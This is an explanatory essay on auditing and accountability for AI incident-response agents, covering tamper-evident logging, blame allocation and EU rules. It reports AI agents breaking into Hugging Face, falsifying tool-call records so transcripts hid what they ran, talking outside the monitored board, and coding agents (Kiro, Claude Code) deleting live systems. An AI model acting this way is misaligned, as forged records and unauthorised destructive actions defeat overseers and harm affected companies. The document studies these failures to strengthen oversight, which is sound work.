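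Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the team needs to send the latest one every few minutes to a system that neither the agent nor the responders can change. This makes the record tamper-evident, but it doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or reveal an event that nobody recorded.

### What outside investigators learned from OpenAI's records

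In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators could learn about the incident in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at the nonprofit METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. Although this security incident was far larger than a payment failure, the investigators had much the same problem as an auditor who arrives after an outage.

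Their main records were 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had shared and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They used these to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. Based on this check, they believe their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they could see a bit over 90% of that activity.

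That is good coverage, but the test started from messages on the board, so it couldn't detect agents that never posted there. Wijk and colleagues found signs of some communication elsewhere, which they think was a small minority of the total.

The order of events was harder to establish. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing it had available, so the investigators estimated them. In the payment incident, the release, the batch job and the failures all began within three minutes, so estimates might not show which came first.

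In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. A chain of fingerprints wouldn't have exposed these entries because they were already false when recorded, so the software that records tool calls has to run where the agent can't reach it.

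OpenAI also controlled the investigators' access. They couldn't question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI gave them further datasets on request. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. On a later visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board, which left much less room for selection. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, so Wijk and colleagues stated at the top whether they considered any unmarked redaction important to their conclusions, and noted in the text where OpenAI had removed context about the main model's training.

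Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They used about \$400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Nor could the investigators rule out that the model had misled them. The analysis was hardly independent by the standard that applies to diagnoses, but they say they couldn't have covered so much data in the time without the model.

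The agreed scope left out how training produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

### Privacy and secrets

Keeping more records makes an incident easier to audit but also creates risks. A payment log can contain names and card numbers, and a configuration file can contain passwords. If the audit record includes every result the agent received, it becomes a second copy of this data, which more people may be able to open, and for longer. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leak and could attract surveillance. They add that too much material may keep a reviewer from finding what matters. This nearly happened to the METR investigators. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping what the likely reviewers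 will need and logging who opens it.

Some of the conflict has technical solutions. Software can remove passwords before saving a result and leave a note that it did so, since no auditor needs the password. It can keep personal data in a separate encrypted store and put only a fingerprint of the data in the chain. When the team deletes the data, the chain remains intact and shows that the data existed. The software should mix a random value into the fingerprint and store that value with the data. Otherwise an attacker could calculate the fingerprint of every possible card number until one matched.

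In the payment incident, the failure rates and connection counts contain no customer data, so the team can keep them for years. The log lines from individual payments are harder to keep, but the auditor may need only a few of them.

### Who answers for a wrong finding

In another version of the incident, the agent wrongly reports that the batch job holds 440 of the 500 connections, and the responder approves pausing the job. Payments keep failing for another 30 minutes because the release had been using the batch job's account.

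| Who | What they controlled | What they should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Whether to pause the job | Why they accepted the count, and what else they had time to check |
| Service owner | The release, the agent's permissions and its workflow | Why the release had the wrong account, and why the workflow didn't include network addresses |
| Employer | Staffing, training and the choice of agent | Whether one person on call could realistically review the request |
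| Tool vendor | What the agent's report displays | Why it presented an account name as if it identified a program |
| Model developer | The model and what its documentation discloses | Whether the developer knew of this kind of error and warned customers |

Bovens discusses "the problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a decision, those holding them to account may find nobody whose share seems large enough to blame. He describes four ways to assign accountability: to the organisation as a whole, to whoever is at the top, to every member equally, or to each person for their own contribution.

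Accountability for an outage works best when the company as a whole answers to customers and regulators, and each person inside it answers for what they controlled. Customers and regulators can't be expected to work out who configured an account. The vendor and the model developer usually answer to the company only as far as their contracts require, so the company needs to secure access to their records in advance. In Splunk's survey, 38% of companies had not settled who owns an agent that misbehaves.

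### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the approver often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what it did, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

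One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received power to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. They received much of the blame. The count of 440 connections is misleading in a similar way. It shows which account opened the connections, but the responder thinks it shows which program did.

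Without a named approver, nobody has a clear duty to stop a bad repair, and every delay during an outage lasts longer because people have to work out who may say yes. These are reasons to name one, even though Elish's argument could suggest that doing so just supplies someone to blame. In administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, an official may take advice but can't hand over the whole decision. Under that rule, a responder who approves whatever the agent recommends has in effect handed over the decision.

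So the team should name an approver, but the approver can fairly answer for the decision only if they have enough time to run at least one check that could prove the finding wrong and can see the evidence, including the checks that failed. They also need the power to refuse, which means that the service has another safe option and nobody punishes them for the time a refusal adds to the outage. If a manager asks why the outage lasted so long after every refusal, the approver no longer has that power, even if the policy grants it.

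Because of these conditions, the audit record should include the request as the approver saw it. A record with only a name and a time proves that a person clicked "approve" and makes it easy to blame them. If the record also shows that the request was their sixtieth that night and omitted the failed query, the forum can ask better questions of the employer and the vendor.

Sometimes the person closest to the failure did have control. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code make and carry out changes to a website from start to finish. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to delete the live database instead of some duplicates. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He chose this arrangement himself, so it is fair to hold him largely responsible.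 That reasoning doesn't apply to an on-call engineer whose employer installed the agent and set its permissions.

### Blameless reviews

Software teams have long tried to avoid looking for someone to blame. In "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture" (2012), John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued that engineers should be able to describe what they did, saw and assumed without fear of punishment. Otherwise, he argued, they will hide the details the company needs to prevent the next failure. In its book on reliability engineering, Google likewise asks reviewers to assume that everyone acted in good faith on the information they had.

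A blameless review can still hold people to account in Bovens's sense. The responder explains the decision to colleagues, who can question it, and the consequence is usually a change to the system. In the payment incident, that change might be a rule that every program has its own database account. Companies that hold blameless reviews often discipline people only for recklessness or deliberate violations, such as bypassing the gate to save time.

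Detailed audit records could undermine this. A record may show that the responder looked at the evidence for eleven seconds, and a manager could use that in a performance review. Engineers who expect this will open every document and leave it on the screen. A company can allow these details in postmortems but bar managers from using them in performance reviews, except in cases of suspected recklessness.

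A blameless review also doesn't determine what the company owes its customers, who may have lost money even if everyone acted carefully. Reviewers should be as suspicious of "the AI made a mistake" as they are of "human error". If they accept either explanation, they may stop before asking why the agent had a misleading account name or permission to act on it.

### The dispute over Kiro

The December 2025 AWS outage, in which Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated a live environment, is an example of a dispute over accountability in which outsiders can't see the record. Both sides agree that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, but they disagree about whether Kiro was to blame.

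The account of the deletion comes from a Financial Times report. Citing that report, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) adds that AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that would normally be required. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

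Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the event was brief, though the Financial Times had put it at 13 hours and Amazon's statement gives no duration.

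The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was about which part of the company it belonged to.

Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault, since Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment with narrower ones. But if the press account is accurate, Kiro's choice was also at fault, because a smaller repair would have avoided the outage. Many developer tools could delete an environment with those permissions, but most do so only when a person tells them to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the most important fact here, whether Kiro deleted the environment.

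"User error" is also an odd name for the fault, because Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, a safeguard only the company could have imposed. If the engineer was following the rules in force, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever wrote those rules and set the permissions. Amazon came closer to this view in March 2026, when it wrote of a retail outage that "our systems allowed" a user error to have too broad an impact.

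An audit record could settle most of the dispute by showing what the engineer asked for, which command Kiro proposed, whether anyone approved it, and which role it ran under. If Kiro used the engineer's own role, as the press reports suggest, the access log might not distinguish Kiro's actions from the engineer's. AWS's new IAM for Agents should make them easier to tell apart. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wrote a postmortem, but it was internal.

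### What EU law requires

The record-keeping and human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't require an incident agent's logs to include the hypotheses it rejected, for example. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the system or sell it under their name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

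Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties come close to the conditions for a fair approval, although neither article says how much time the person must have.

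An incident agent would most plausibly be classed as high-risk if it were a safety component of critical infrastructure. Annex III of the Act lists road traffic, the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud services and data centres. According to the Act's recitals, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety, as does a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Components meant solely for cybersecurity are excluded. An agent that manages a data centre's fire protection could therefore qualify, but one that investigates failed card payments almost certainly wouldn't.

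A company can also bring an ordinary agent under these rules by changing what the agent is used for. If a power company puts a general-purpose agent in charge of a safety function on the grid, Article 25 can make the company the provider, with all the provider's duties. Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers, so an agent that scores how well responders handle incidents could be high-risk even if using it for diagnosis isn't.

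These duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but that summer an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Two other EU laws already govern some incidents, whether or not anyone used AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that each member state puts into national law, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, even if no attack caused them.

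| Report | DORA, major incidents | NIS2, significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Second | Within 72 hours of the first report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Final | Within a month of the second report | Within a month of the second report |

The final incident report under DORA or NIS2 must cover the root cause, so an agent's wrong diagnosis could reach a regulator. DORA gives a firm's management body ultimate responsibility for its technology risks. The firm also remains fully responsible for its duties when it buys in a service, so a bank must answer to its regulator even if a vendor supplied the agent. NIS2 requires member states to ensure that an organisation's management body approves and oversees its security measures and can be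 held liable for infringements.

If the payment company is a licensed payment institution, DORA applies to it. Twelve minutes at a 9% failure rate would probably not count as a major incident, because the thresholds include two hours of downtime for a critical service and 10% of a normal day's transactions. The company would still have to record the incident and have procedures for finding and documenting its root cause. But neither DORA nor NIS2 specifically requires it to keep the agent's prompt, its tool calls or the evidence shown to the approver.

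Many companies that use incident agents have even fewer duties. An online shop that sells its own goods will usually fall outside DORA and often outside NIS2, and its agent won't be high-risk under the AI Act even after December 2027. Data protection law limits what personal data the shop may keep about an incident, but the shop's own policy and its contract with the vendor determine whether records of the agent's queries and the responder's approval still exist six months later.
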